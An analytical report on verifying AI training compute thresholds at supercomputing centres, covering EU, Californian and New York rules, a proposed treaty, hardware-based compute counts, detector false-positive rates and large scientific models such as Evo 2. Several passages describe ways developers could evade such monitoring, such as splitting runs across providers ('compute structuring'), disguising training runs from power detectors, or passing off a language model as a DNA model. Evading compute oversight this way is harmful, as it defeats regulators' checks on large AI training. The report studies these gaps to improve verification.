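Most rules on AI training apply only above a compute threshold, so a verifier may have no reason to classify small jobs, and a job that is never classified can't cause a false alarm. The verifier can calculate the most operations a job could have performed from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without knowing what the job computed. If that maximum is below the threshold, the verifier can clear the job without using a classifier. How much scientific work this clears depends on the threshold and on how the verifier counts compute.

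### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The EU uses two compute thresholds under its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable and poses a systemic risk. The lower threshold comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that a draft suggested 10^22. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026.

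California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning, and that the model must also be trained on broad data, produce general output and suit many different tasks. New York's threshold is identical, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version of the law in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

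The United States also had a federal reporting rule, Executive Order 14110, from October 2023 until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Its main threshold was 10^26 operations, and a lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order required owners to report large computing clusters, whatever the clusters were used for.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in late 2026 |
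|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 operations (guideline) | Applies |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | In force |
| California | 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10^22 (approval) and 10^24 (ban) operations; 16 H100s outside monitored facilities | Proposal |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological sequence data; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Rescinded January 2025 |

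Except for the two hardware limits, these thresholds apply only to model training and so don't cover simulations, however large. A simulation's size matters only because a monitor may not yet know that the run is a simulation.

### Three ways to count

The first method is to count the operations that the program performs. For a language model, guidelines from the European Commission (2025) accept the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The guidelines count operations in all number formats equally, so one FP64 multiplication counts the same as one FP8 multiplication.

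The second method uses the hardware. The guidelines give the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average utilisation. A verifier who can't trust the operator's figure for U has to set it to 1. The result is then a ceiling, because no program can exceed the chip's peak speed. The guidelines put that speed at 989 trillion operations per second for an H100, which is its 16-bit figure. At that speed, 2,800 chip-hours are enough to reach 10^22 operations.

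Even an honestly reported utilisation figure (U) can overstate how much arithmetic a run performs, because NVIDIA's utilisation counter can show nearly 100% for a memory-bound simulation that leaves most of the arithmetic units idle.

The third method ignores jobs and adds up installed capacity, the number of operations per second that the hardware could perform.

If the operator might be hiding a training run, the verifier can safely clear a job only by using the ceiling from the second method, because counting actual operations means trusting either the program or the counters. At centres where users must state a time limit when they submit a job, the verifier can also calculate the ceiling before the job runs by multiplying that limit by the number of chips.

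### A full Linpack run

HPL is the large job whose operations are easiest to count, because solving a system of n equations always takes about (2/3)n³ operations. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives n = 37,647,359 for LineShine, the machine that leads the list. A run of that size takes 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or 4.5 hours at LineShine's measured speed.

The formula gives the correct running time for El Capitan's first record run. TOP500 lists a matrix of 25,446,528 rows and a speed of 1.742 exaflops, which gives 1.1 × 10^22 operations and a running time of 6,306 seconds, exactly the time Lockwood reports. A smaller machine at the same laboratory, 12th in the November 2025 ranking, used a matrix of 8,294,400 rows. Its run took 3.8 × 10^20 operations, far below every threshold in the table.

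By this count, HPL on the largest machines crosses only the treaty's lower threshold. LineShine's processors can perform about 1.1 × 10^19 FP16 operations per second, so by the hardware count, 4.5 hours on the whole machine come to 1.8 × 10^23 operations. That is also above the EU's lower threshold and the old US threshold for biological data. The two counts differ by only a factor of five because HPL reaches 80% of LineShine's FP64 peak and the machine is only four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64.

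Emulating double precision can raise even the count of actual operations. The FP8 method of Uchino and colleagues replaces each FP64 matrix multiplication with 36 in FP8. If a GPU machine solved LineShine's HPL problem this way, it would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, and the guidelines' method counts each FP8 operation in full. The count for the same equations would then exceed the level at which the treaty bans training. A library update could cause the same jump in a materials code that spends most of its time on matrix products, with no change to the science. A regulator could avoid this by counting each emulated multiplication once, but would have to know that the program was emulating FP64.

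### A climate run counted twice

The two counts are much further apart for a climate model. Klocke and colleagues plan to simulate 13 months with ICON, which would occupy 20,480 of JUPITER's chips for about 2.7 days. They do not give a total number of operations, but another benchmark allows a rough estimate.

The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves a large sparse set of equations and, like most climate codes, is limited by memory speed. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists 22.0 petaflops (10^15 operations per second) for LineShine, 17.4 for El Capitan and 14.1 for Frontier. Each result is about 1% of the machine's HPL score, while Aurora's is about half that share. JUPITER has no HPCG result, but its HPL score is about one exaflop, so 1% would be 10^16 operations per second. A 2.7-day run at that rate would perform about 2 × 10^21 operations.

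The hardware count uses the 16-bit peak of the same chips. Each contains a GPU of the H100's generation, so the total is

20,480 chips × 235,000 seconds × 989 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^24 operations.

This is about 2,000 times the first estimate. A factor of about 20 comes from comparing 16-bit peak speed with FP64 speed on HPL, and a factor of about 100 from the time the arithmetic units spend waiting for memory. Three thresholds, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24, lie between the two estimates. The run is too small to need approval under the treaty if measured by operations performed, but nearly five times the size at which the treaty bans training if measured by hardware capacity. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute to within 30%, a margin far smaller than the difference between these estimates.

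The estimate of 2 × 10^21 is approximate, since ICON may use its chips better than HPCG does. But ICON would have to use them more than four times as well to reach 10^22, and that would still leave a several-hundredfold gap.

One simulation on LineShine has a published speed, so it doesn't need this kind of estimate. Dongarra reports that a human brain simulation with 86 billion neurons sustained 24.44 petaflops on 18,432 nodes. Those nodes have an FP16 peak of 8.9 exaflops, 364 times as high. In one day, the simulation would perform 2.1 × 10^21 operations on hardware capable of 7.7 × 10^23. This ratio is smaller than ICON's largely because LineShine gains less speed from short number formats than a GPU machine does.

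The hardware count also depends on which low-precision format the verifier chooses. A drug-screening campaign on LineShine, which combines AI with physical simulation, took 22.6 hours on 20,480 nodes. In that time, the nodes could have performed up to 2.0 × 10^23 operations in FP64, 8.0 × 10^23 in FP16 or 3.2 × 10^24 in INT8. Of these three counts, only the INT8 one exceeds the treaty's upper threshold. FP16 is the more sensible choice if the rule concerns training, since INT8 is better suited to inference.

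### Thousands of small jobs

A verifier can't just compare each job with the threshold, because operators often split a long training run into a chain of jobs, and some may do so to avoid a rule. Rahman and Tajdari describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that none handles enough to report. The obvious defence is to add up the compute used by all of a user's or project's jobs.

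Adding up jobs has a large effect on science. Suppose that a molecular-dynamics project has an allocation of one million H100-hours and uses it for 5,000 independent simulations, each on four GPUs for 50 hours. These are the totals if each GPU sustains one trillion FP64 operations per second, a figure chosen for illustration:

| | FP64 operations performed | 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One job | 7.2 × 10^17 | 7.1 × 10^20 |
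| All 5,000 jobs | 3.6 × 10^21 | 3.6 × 10^24 |

Each job is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold, whether measured by capacity or by operations performed. By capacity, the first 15 jobs together exceed 10^22, and the whole project exceeds 10^24. The total number of operations performed is below every threshold.

Adding up compute across jobs is meaningful for a training run because all its jobs contribute to one set of weights, but the 5,000 simulations don't produce anything comparable. A verifier could therefore add up only jobs that read files written by earlier ones, as a resumed training run must. Most of the jobs in the example would then be counted separately, but the jobs in a long climate simulation would still be added together, because it also resumes from a saved state. The verifier would also need storage records, which power meters and chip counters don't provide.

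Simulations can also produce training data for neural networks. For the EU's 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. The Commission mentions only forward passes in its instructions, which suggests that it had data from other neural networks in mind. It is unclear whether the computation behind a private archive of physical simulations would count. If it did, a simulation could add to a model's legal total even though it isn't training.

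### Rules on installed capacity

A rule on cluster size would cover a supercomputer even if nobody had ever trained a neural network on it. The old executive order set its limit for a cluster in one data centre, with fast links between machines, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. About 101,000 H100s would reach that limit in 16-bit arithmetic. LineShine would be below the limit in every format, with a peak of 2.7 × 10^18 operations per second in FP64, 1.1 × 10^19 in FP16 and 4.0 × 10^19 in INT8.

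El Capitan is a closer case. It has 44,544 accelerators, by Lockwood's count, so it would cross the threshold if each could perform more than 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second. Chipmakers publish several peak speeds for the same chip, depending on the number format and whether the chip skips zeros. A rule that refers to a "theoretical maximum" therefore needs to specify the format and whether skipped zeros count.

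The treaty's limit of 16 H100s is more than 6,000 times lower. In 16-bit arithmetic, 33 of LineShine's more than 22,000 nodes would exceed it. Almost any GPU machine in the TOP500 would too. The last machine on the November 2026 list reaches 2.857 petaflops in FP64, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). Matching that speed would take nearly 80 GPUs even if they were NVIDIA B200s, which each have a native FP64 peak of 37 trillion operations per second.

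LineShine also shows why the unit of measurement matters. It is the world's leading supercomputer but has no GPUs, so it would have no relevant hardware under a rule that counted only GPUs. Under a rule based on 16-bit speed, it would count as about 11,000 H100s.

Cluster rules don't exclude any kind of scientific work at a covered site. If they only require the owner to register the machine, there is no detector, so no simulation can be flagged. If they require monitoring of everything that runs there, as the treaty would, the detector's false-positive rate applies to every job at the site unless a separate threshold excludes the small ones.

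### What size alone excludes

The next table uses the cautious count, which treats every chip-hour as if the chip ran at its peak 16-bit rate. The third column shows how long the 20,480 JUPITER chips used in the ICON run would take to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | H100-hours | Time on 20,480 chips | Examples excluded by size | Examples a classifier would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
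| 10^22 | 2,800 | 8 minutes | Two-day jobs on one four-GPU node | Most long jobs on hundreds of chips |
| 10^23 | 28,000 | 1.4 hours | A month on 32 chips | LineShine's HPL run |
| 10^24 | 280,000 | 14 hours | LineShine's HPL run; a day on 4,096 chips | ICON's 13-month simulation; the million-hour project, if added up |
| 10^25 | 2.8 million | 5.7 days | ICON's 13-month simulation | More than a week on most of a leading GPU machine |
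| 10^26 | 28 million | 57 days | Nearly all scientific work | Campaigns that occupy a leading machine for months |

Almost no simulations are large enough to cause a false alarm at 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, and the same is true at 10^25 for most centres. Perlmutter has 7,168 A100s, each with a 16-bit peak of about 300 trillion operations per second, so all of them together could perform at most 5.8 × 10^24 such operations in a month. The 75,703 jobs in the survey by Cankur and colleagues therefore could not have reached 10^25 even combined.

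Most jobs fall below even the lowest threshold. In the same survey, 85% of jobs used a single node with four A100s, which would need 96 days at peak speed to reach 10^22 FLOP. But the larger jobs are also the hardest to distinguish from training, so once a verifier has ruled out the small jobs, a false-positive rate measured on all jobs no longer applies to those that remain.

A centre that the verifier trusts could count actual operations, which would exclude many more runs. At its HPCG speed, all of LineShine would need 5.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, 53 days to reach 10^23 and 1.4 years to reach 10^24, so memory-bound climate and fluid codes would almost never reach the treaty's upper threshold. Codes that multiply large matrices could reach it sooner, since LineShine performs 10^24 operations in 5.3 days at its HPL speed. The 10^26 threshold is out of reach for both kinds of code.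 Even all 500 machines on the TOP500 running together, with a combined HPL speed that 翁 reports as 19.57 exaflops, would need 59 days to reach it.

Legislators may change the thresholds. The European Commission must adjust the 10^25 figure when technology requires it, and a California State Assembly analysis says a state department may advise on redefining which developers the law covers. If a rule moved from 10^26 to 10^24, a machine like JUPITER could cross the threshold in 14 hours instead of two months. A verifier who relied on hardware capacity would then need a classifier for many of the largest simulations.

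## From an error rate to the number of researchers wrongly flagged

A false-positive rate applies only to work that is not training. To calculate how many jobs would be wrongly flagged, a regulator also has to know how much of a supercomputer's work is not training, how many decisions the detector makes about each job, and which jobs are too small to check.

### How supercomputer time divides between simulation and AI

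INCITE (2026), the main programme through which scientists get time on the American supercomputers Aurora, Frontier and Polaris, publishes a short summary of each project. The summaries show which projects train a model and which only mention AI. The table sorts 75 of them. A node-hour is one node in use for one hour, and the amount of computing it represents varies by machine.

| What the summary describes | Projects | Node-hours, millions | Share of node-hours |
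|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly training a model | 8 | 7.8 | 11% |
| Simulation combined with machine learning | 15 | 13.2 | 19% |
| Simulation, with machine learning mentioned in passing | 7 | 5.1 | 7% |
| No machine learning | 45 | 43.2 | 62% |

Machine learning appears in 30 of the 75 summaries (40%), but only eight projects (11%) mainly train a model. One team, for example, will only run simulations of combustion in a hypersonic engine, but says its data could help others improve machine-learning models. Titles can also mislead. "AI-Controlled Adaptive Modeling of Subsurface Geothermal Systems" is mostly a simulation of water flowing through hot rock, with an AI program adjusting the simulation.

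The second row is the hardest to interpret because the summaries don't give the hours each project spends on simulation and on training. In one project, researchers plan to run more than a million simulations of fusion plasma and train networks on the results. Another project alternates between simulation and training, using a model to choose which materials to simulate next. If all 15 projects spent all their hours on training, the training share would be 30% instead of 11%.

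The 11% could also be too high, because projects that train models also do other work. AuroraGPT, which builds language models for science, will also evaluate them on scientific tasks. Its 3.1 million node-hours are 39% of the time in the first row, so one award can noticeably change the share.

INCITE covers 60% of the available time on these machines, according to the OLCF. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) reports that a second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), gets 10 to 30% of each machine. The Department of Energy (2025) announced ALCC awards of more than 38 million node-hours for 56 projects. If none of the ALCC time went to training, the 7.8 million hours would be about 7% of the two programmes' combined time. If half of it did, training's share would be about 25%.

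The share also depends on whether one counts jobs, job-hours or energy. Chu and colleagues compared machine-learning jobs with others on the Dutch cluster Lisa in 2022, treating every job on a GPU node as machine learning. These jobs made up 9% of submissions by the study's summary, or 12% by its daily averages. They ran for an average of 2.7 hours, against 0.8 for the rest, so they accounted for about 31% of all job-hours. They also used 39% of the energy. None of these figures measures training alone, because the GPU jobs include inference and probably some simulations.

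### How far a flag can be trusted

The precision of a flag is easiest to work out as odds. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the odds that a flag is correct are

correct flags / false flags = (r / f) × b / (1 − b).

Rahman and Tajdari report a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, so a flag from such a detector multiplies the odds that a job is training by r / f, or about 32. If one job in ten is training, the odds are 1 to 9 before the flag and 32 to 9 after it, which is a precision of 78%.

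The next table applies these rates to the 75,703 jobs that Cankur and colleagues recorded on Perlmutter in one month. They did not label jobs as AI or simulation, so the base rates are assumptions.

| Jobs of the kind sought | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (7,570) | 7,487 | 2,085 | 78% |
| 1% (757) | 749 | 2,293 | 25% |
| 8 jobs | 8 | 2,316 | 0.3% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because most jobs in every row are not training. Precision falls because there are fewer correct flags. With these error rates, most flags are wrong once training makes up less than about 3% of jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's precision was 97.39%, but more than half of their recordings were of training.

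The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast for Perlmutter. It uses 3.06% as a rate per job, although that figure appears to be a rate per 30-second window and comes mostly from non-scientific work.

The last row would apply to a rule aimed only at very large training runs. For half of that rule's flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule for sample sizes, a tester would need about 29,000 randomly chosen jobs without a false alarm to demonstrate a rate that low.

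The last row also holds only if nobody trains smaller models. If 10% of the jobs were training and only eight of them were the kind sought, the detector would flag about 7,500 of the other training jobs, in addition to about 2,100 false alarms.

Precision can be calculated for hours as well as for jobs. Suppose that all the GPU jobs on Lisa were training and that the same error rates applied. The base rate would be 9% of jobs, and 76% of flagged jobs would be training. Measured in job-hours, the base rate would be 31%, and 94% of flagged job-hours would be training. Both precision figures would be correct, so someone selling the detector could quote the higher one and a scientist objecting to it could quote the lower one.

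### False alarms add up over a long job

Most detectors judge short windows, and a long job contains many of them. If the false-positive rate is 1% per five-minute window and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n windows is

1 − 0.99^n.

A two-hour job has 24 windows and a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. A one-day job has 288 windows and a 94% chance. At 48 hours, the longest that Perlmutter's queues allow, the chance is 99.7%. A verifier who investigated every flagged window would therefore investigate almost every long simulation.

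But windows from the same job are rarely independent, because a simulation does much the same thing all day. Across 1,000 day-long simulations, which have 288,000 windows in total, a published error rate of 1% means 2,880 flagged windows, however they are spread across jobs. If the errors are random, the detector flags about 945 jobs at least once. If they depend entirely on the program, it flags 10 jobs all day and never flags the other 990.

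The same uncertainty affects the Perlmutter example. A single-node job there lasts about 55 minutes on average, or 110 windows of 30 seconds. If one flagged window is enough to flag the job, a detector with an error rate of 3.06% per window could flag anywhere from 3% to 97% of such jobs, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated. The rule for combining windows can therefore matter far more than a small improvement in the rate per window.

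### Combining windows into one decision

Kimpson and colleagues designed a test that keeps the false-alarm rate low however long the verifier watches. Their power detector gives each five-minute window a score, and the test handles the scores as follows:

1. Compare the score with those of 5,000 windows in which the data centre's main load was inference. If k of them scored at least as high, set p = (1 + k) / 5,001. A small p means that inference rarely scores so high.
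2. Convert p into a multiplier, e = 1 / (2√p).
3. Multiply the e-values of all windows so far, and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

A typical inference window has p = 0.5, which gives a multiplier of 0.71. An unusual window with p = 0.01 gives 5, and one that outscores all 5,000 gives 35. One unlucky window does little harm, because after a multiplier of 5, five typical windows bring the product back down to 0.88.

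The formula for e makes its average 1 when every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, as it is for inference. The product therefore does not tend to grow. If the windows are independent, a theorem called Ville's inequality says that the chance of the product ever exceeding 1,000 is at most one in 1,000.

Kimpson and colleagues checked this on 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. The test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% per day, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.44%. Raising an alarm at the first flagged window would give the 94% calculated above. They also tried counting flagged windows, which produced two false alarms on the same days. However, that method requires the verifier to fix the observation time in advance, and it caught fewer disguised training runs.

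This correction protects inference, which has no steady rhythm in Kimpson and colleagues' model, but it would not protect a simulation with a steady, training-like cycle. If each of the simulation's windows outscored all 5,000 inference windows, the product would reach 35 × 35, or about 1,250, after two windows. The verifier would get an alarm within ten minutes, as it would for real training. Kimpson and colleagues did not run this test on non-AI loads, but their other decision rules flagged every trace of a non-AI loop with such a cycle.

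A simulation that resembles training less closely might also be flagged. Some of the disguised training runs in the study exceeded the detector's usual threshold in only 8 to 20% of windows, and the combined test still caught all of them within six hours. It would presumably also flag a simulation with similar scores. Watching for longer reduces false alarms when the errors are random, but makes them more likely when the program itself causes the errors.

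Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms at a real facility could be correlated, and say that a verifier would calibrate the test on that facility's own windows. This would help only partly. If 5% of the comparison windows come from a steady simulation code and have the highest scores, the code's p-values will lie between 0 and 0.05 when it runs again. A typical value of 0.025 gives a multiplier of 3.2, so the product reaches 1,000 after about six windows, or half an hour. The test would flag nearly every long run of that code, even though the error rate for randomly chosen windows would be correct. The verifier has to run the test on whole jobs to find out how many innocent ones it flags.

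### What a size limit removes

A verifier can reduce false flags by skipping jobs too small to matter. On Perlmutter, 64,183 of the 75,703 jobs (85%) used one node. Excluding them leaves 11,520 to check, although the verifier would still have to add up related jobs.

If the detector wrongly flags 3.06% of jobs of every size, this limit reduces the false flags from about 2,300 a month to about 350. If all eight target training runs use several nodes, precision rises from 0.3% to 2.2%, but 98% of the flags would still be wrong.

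But the rate is probably higher for large jobs, because they are harder to tell from training. In the extreme case, all 2,300 false flags would fall on the larger jobs. The detector would then wrongly flag 20% of them, and the size limit would prevent no false alarms.

The limit also removes much less work than the number of jobs suggests. At 55 minutes each, the single-node jobs used about 59,000 node-hours. Perlmutter's 1,792 GPU nodes could provide 1.33 million in the same month. One job running on half of those nodes for a day would use 21,500 node-hours, more than a third of the single-node total.

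### A range for one month

Cankur and colleagues do not give the total node-hours of the larger jobs, but their figures give rough limits. These jobs used at least two nodes and ran for about two hours on average in most size classes, so they took at least about 46,000 node-hours. They took at most 1.27 million, which assumes that every GPU node was busy all month. The table assumes that almost none of the jobs are training and that the flagged jobs are of average size.

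| Assumption | Jobs wrongly flagged | Node-hours in those jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs checked, 3.06% flagged | 2,300 | 3,200 to 41,000 |
| Single-node jobs excluded, 3.06% of the rest flagged | 350 | 1,400 to 39,000 |
| Single-node jobs excluded, 20% of the rest flagged | 2,300 | 9,000 to 260,000 |
| Single-node jobs excluded, 0.1% of the rest flagged | 12 | 50 to 1,300 |

The first two rows show that the size limit removes 85% of the wrongly flagged jobs but only about 1,800 of the wrongly flagged node-hours. A regulator worried about paperwork would care about the number of jobs, while one worried about lost research would care more about the hours.

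The last row applies the false-alarm limit that Kimpson and colleagues set for their combined test to each job separately. Nobody has shown that a detector can meet this limit on simulations. The third row is the extreme case in which larger jobs cause all the errors. The estimates in these two rows range from 12 to 2,300 jobs a month, and the published error rates do not narrow that range because they were not measured on large simulations.

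### From jobs to people

A verifier is likely to contact a research team about a flagged job, so a team's risk of being wrongly contacted also grows with the number of jobs it runs. The summaries of 45 INCITE projects do not mention machine learning. If each project runs 100 large jobs in a year and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of jobs at random, each has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm, and about four of the 45 teams would have to explain themselves. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the chance rises to 96%, and about 43 teams would have to do so.

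If errors depend on the program and each team uses only one, a rate of 3.06% would affect one or two of the 45 teams, but the detector would flag all their jobs. The average award among these projects is about 960,000 node-hours, so a year of a team's work could be at stake. This could make it impossible for a few groups to work, whereas errors spread across all the teams would be a small nuisance for nearly everyone.

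A limit on job size would do little to protect these teams from false alarms, because the programme exists for large computations. One group studying how drugs act on cell receptors runs its molecular simulations on more than 20,000 GPU chips at once. Another, which studies how light changes materials, has used 60,000 GPUs on Aurora. Its software combines quantum-mechanical simulation with neural networks that predict the motion of atoms, and it uses low-precision arithmetic to save time. Such a job would exceed any reasonable size limit and has several of the features that a detector treats as signs of AI training.

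The number of people affected by a flag also varies. Some INCITE summaries name a single investigator. The summary for the largest lattice QCD project names 16, from ten institutions, who share three million node-hours on two machines. A false alarm that halted their simulations would interrupt the work of all 16, plus any students and staff the summary does not list.

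## Large scientific AI models: correctly detected, possibly not the target

Some of the largest scientific computing jobs are AI training runs. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, trained a DNA model called Evo 2 using about two thirds as much computation as was used to train the language model DeepSeek-V3. A detector that flagged this run as training would be correct. But if the rule being enforced was meant to cover only general-purpose AI, the run would not be an intended target, and a more accurate detector would still flag it.

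Evo 2 is a scientific foundation model, a large network trained on scientific data for use in many tasks. Few such models are this large, but their training runs are the scientific computing jobs most likely to reach a compute threshold.

### The 6ND estimate

The usual estimate of six operations per weight and token can be written as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model processes. Nearly all the weights are entries in matrices. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight and token. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size. One gives the gradient for the weights, and the other passes the error back to the layer before. That adds the other four operations.

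Evo 2 has 40.3 billion weights and processed 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA, so

C ≈ 6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.25 × 10^24 operations.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues give the same figure in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* and note that it ignores sequence length. Evo 2 isn't a pure transformer, and the last part of its training used sequences of up to a million letters, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

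The token count D has to include repeats. EvolutionaryScale, the developer of the protein model ESM3, lists 98 billion weights, 771 billion unique tokens and 10^24 operations. Putting the unique tokens into the formula gives only 4.5 × 10^23 operations. The published total implies about 1.8 trillion tokens, so training must have gone through the data more than twice. A verifier who estimated compute from the size of the dataset would have wrongly placed ESM3 below a 10^24 threshold.

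The formula can also underestimate training operations for other reasons. EDEN is a family of DNA models from Basecamp Research and NVIDIA. Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, report up to 1.95 × 10^24 operations for it. With 28 billion weights and 9.7 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 1.63 × 10^24. The formula omits the computation that relates tokens to one another (attention) and the blank tokens that pad short sequences, and either could account for some of the difference.

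### The largest models by field

Biology has the largest scientific models with published compute. In the table, the EDEN figure comes from Munsamy and colleagues, the ESMC figure from its developer's model card (Biohub's *ESMC 600M*), and the others from Brixi and colleagues. The last two rows are language models, for comparison.

| Model | Learns from | Weights, billions | Training operations | Highest threshold passed |
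|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 40.3 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| EDEN | DNA, mostly of microbes | 28 | 1.95 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 98 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 100 | 6.0 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| ESMC | Proteins | 6 | 2.37 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 7 | 1.26 × 10^22 | 10^22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 671 (37 per token) | 3.28 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 | Text | 405 | 3.64 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

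Each of the biological models was trained with less than a quarter of 10^25 operations, but an estimate based on the hardware count can be higher. 张 (2026), in *AI模型解读三十亿碱基的“语法”*, reports that Evo 2 trained on more than 2,000 NVIDIA processors for several months. If these were H100s and the run took 60 days, their 16-bit capacity over that time was about 1.03 × 10^25 operations. A verifier who distrusted the operator's figures could not rule out that the run had crossed the EU's upper threshold.

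It is unclear how fast the training compute of these models will grow. Evo 2 used almost 180 times as much as Evo 1. But in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov surveyed more than 360 biological models for the research group Epoch AI and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, then a marked slowdown. In the ESM line, compute has even fallen. The largest version of ESMC, released in 2026 by Biohub, a research organisation that took over EvolutionaryScale, used less than a quarter of ESM3's compute.

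The biggest weather and climate models by number of weights come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ORBIT*, scaled a climate model to 113 billion weights and sustained up to 1.6 exaflops on 49,152 GPUs of the supercomputer Frontier. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORBIT-2*, describe a successor that adds fine detail to coarse climate data. It has 10 billion weights and reached 1.8 exaflops on 32,768 GPUs. These speeds come from scaling tests, which can be short, so they don't show how much computation the finished models took. A run sustained at 1.6 exaflops would pass a threshold of 10^23 operations in 17 hours, 10^24 in a week and 10^25 in 72 days.

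An ordinary research team could not get enough computing time for the last of these. The 49,152 GPUs fill about 6,100 of Frontier's nodes, so running them for 72 days would use almost 11 million node-hours. The eight INCITE projects that mainly train models have 7.8 million node-hours combined.

The largest of those eight awards gives AuroraGPT 3.1 million node-hours. If the team used all of them on the supercomputer Aurora, which has roughly 10,000 nodes, at the machine's mixed-precision Linpack speed, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Training runs slower than Linpack, and the team will also use some of the time for evaluation. A third of that speed would give about 4 × 10^24 operations, more than were used to train Evo 2. More such projects may follow, since *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the order that set up the programme, directs the Energy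 Department to integrate the resources it uses for the mission into one platform.

Other well-known scientific models are much smaller. Microsoft's weather model, also called Aurora, has 1.3 billion weights, as does Walrus, a 2025 model of fluids and similar systems from the research collaboration Polymathic AI. The medium version of Meta's UMA, which predicts the energies and forces of atoms in molecules and materials, has 1.4 billion weights but uses only a small part of them for any one structure. By the 6ND estimate, a model with 1.3 billion weights would have to process 13 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations, which is more tokens than the far larger Evo 2 or EDEN processed. Models of this size are therefore unlikely to pass any threshold except the treaty's lowest, at 10^22.

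### Why the hardware does not reveal the subject

Chips carry out the same operations on a matrix whether its numbers came from a genome or a novel. A training detector could still tell fields apart if each used its own kind of network, but the designs are converging. EDEN copies the design of the language model Llama 3.1 and also learns by predicting the next token. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that EDEN's developers compared the Llama design with two newer ones, Mamba and Hyena, and chose Llama's because it made the best use of extra computation as the models grew.

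Evo 2 differs from most language models because it combines attention with convolutions, which slide a filter along the sequence. A sensitive probe might pick up that difference, but it would identify only the type of layer, and developers can train the same layers on text. The rest of the run followed the usual practice for language models. Brixi and colleagues split the training across chips with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, which produce the kinds of network traffic found in any large run. They also started with short sequences and moved to longer ones, which they note is common practice among language-model developers.

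The size of the vocabulary is a more promising clue. A language model such as Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and its final layer has one weight for each pairing of a token with an internal value. With Evo 2's 8,192 internal values, that layer would have about a billion weights, or 2.6% of a model of Evo 2's size. Evo 2 reads single bytes, which have only 256 possible values, so its final layer can be about 500 times smaller. It is unknown whether any sensor could measure this difference. A developer who wanted to pass off a language model as a DNA model could also easily remove it by training the model to read text one byte at a time.

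The volume of data loaded may also help distinguish weather models from language models, since a network that reads maps of the whole atmosphere may load much more data per operation than one that reads text. This does not help with DNA models such as EDEN, whose training data would fill about 10 terabytes at one byte per letter, no more than the text for a large language model.

The MIT Supercloud challenge comes closest to testing whether telemetry can separate fields, because two of its 26 networks were for molecules. But Tang and colleagues' classifier learned to recognise network designs, and the molecular networks have an unusual structure. Its ability to tell them from an image-classification network doesn't show that it could tell a DNA transformer from a text transformer. A proper test would train one network twice with identical settings, once on DNA and once on text, and compare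 the recordings. Based on the argument about identical traces, the recordings would probably differ very little.

### Other ways to establish what a model is for

A verifier who can't tell a run's purpose from telemetry has to learn it from the developer's declaration, the training data or the model.

Declarations take little effort, and they may be enough for a national laboratory with a published project summary. But they are weakest in the cases that matter most. If a rule exempts science, anyone with a forbidden language model has a reason to describe it as scientific, and telemetry would be consistent with that description.

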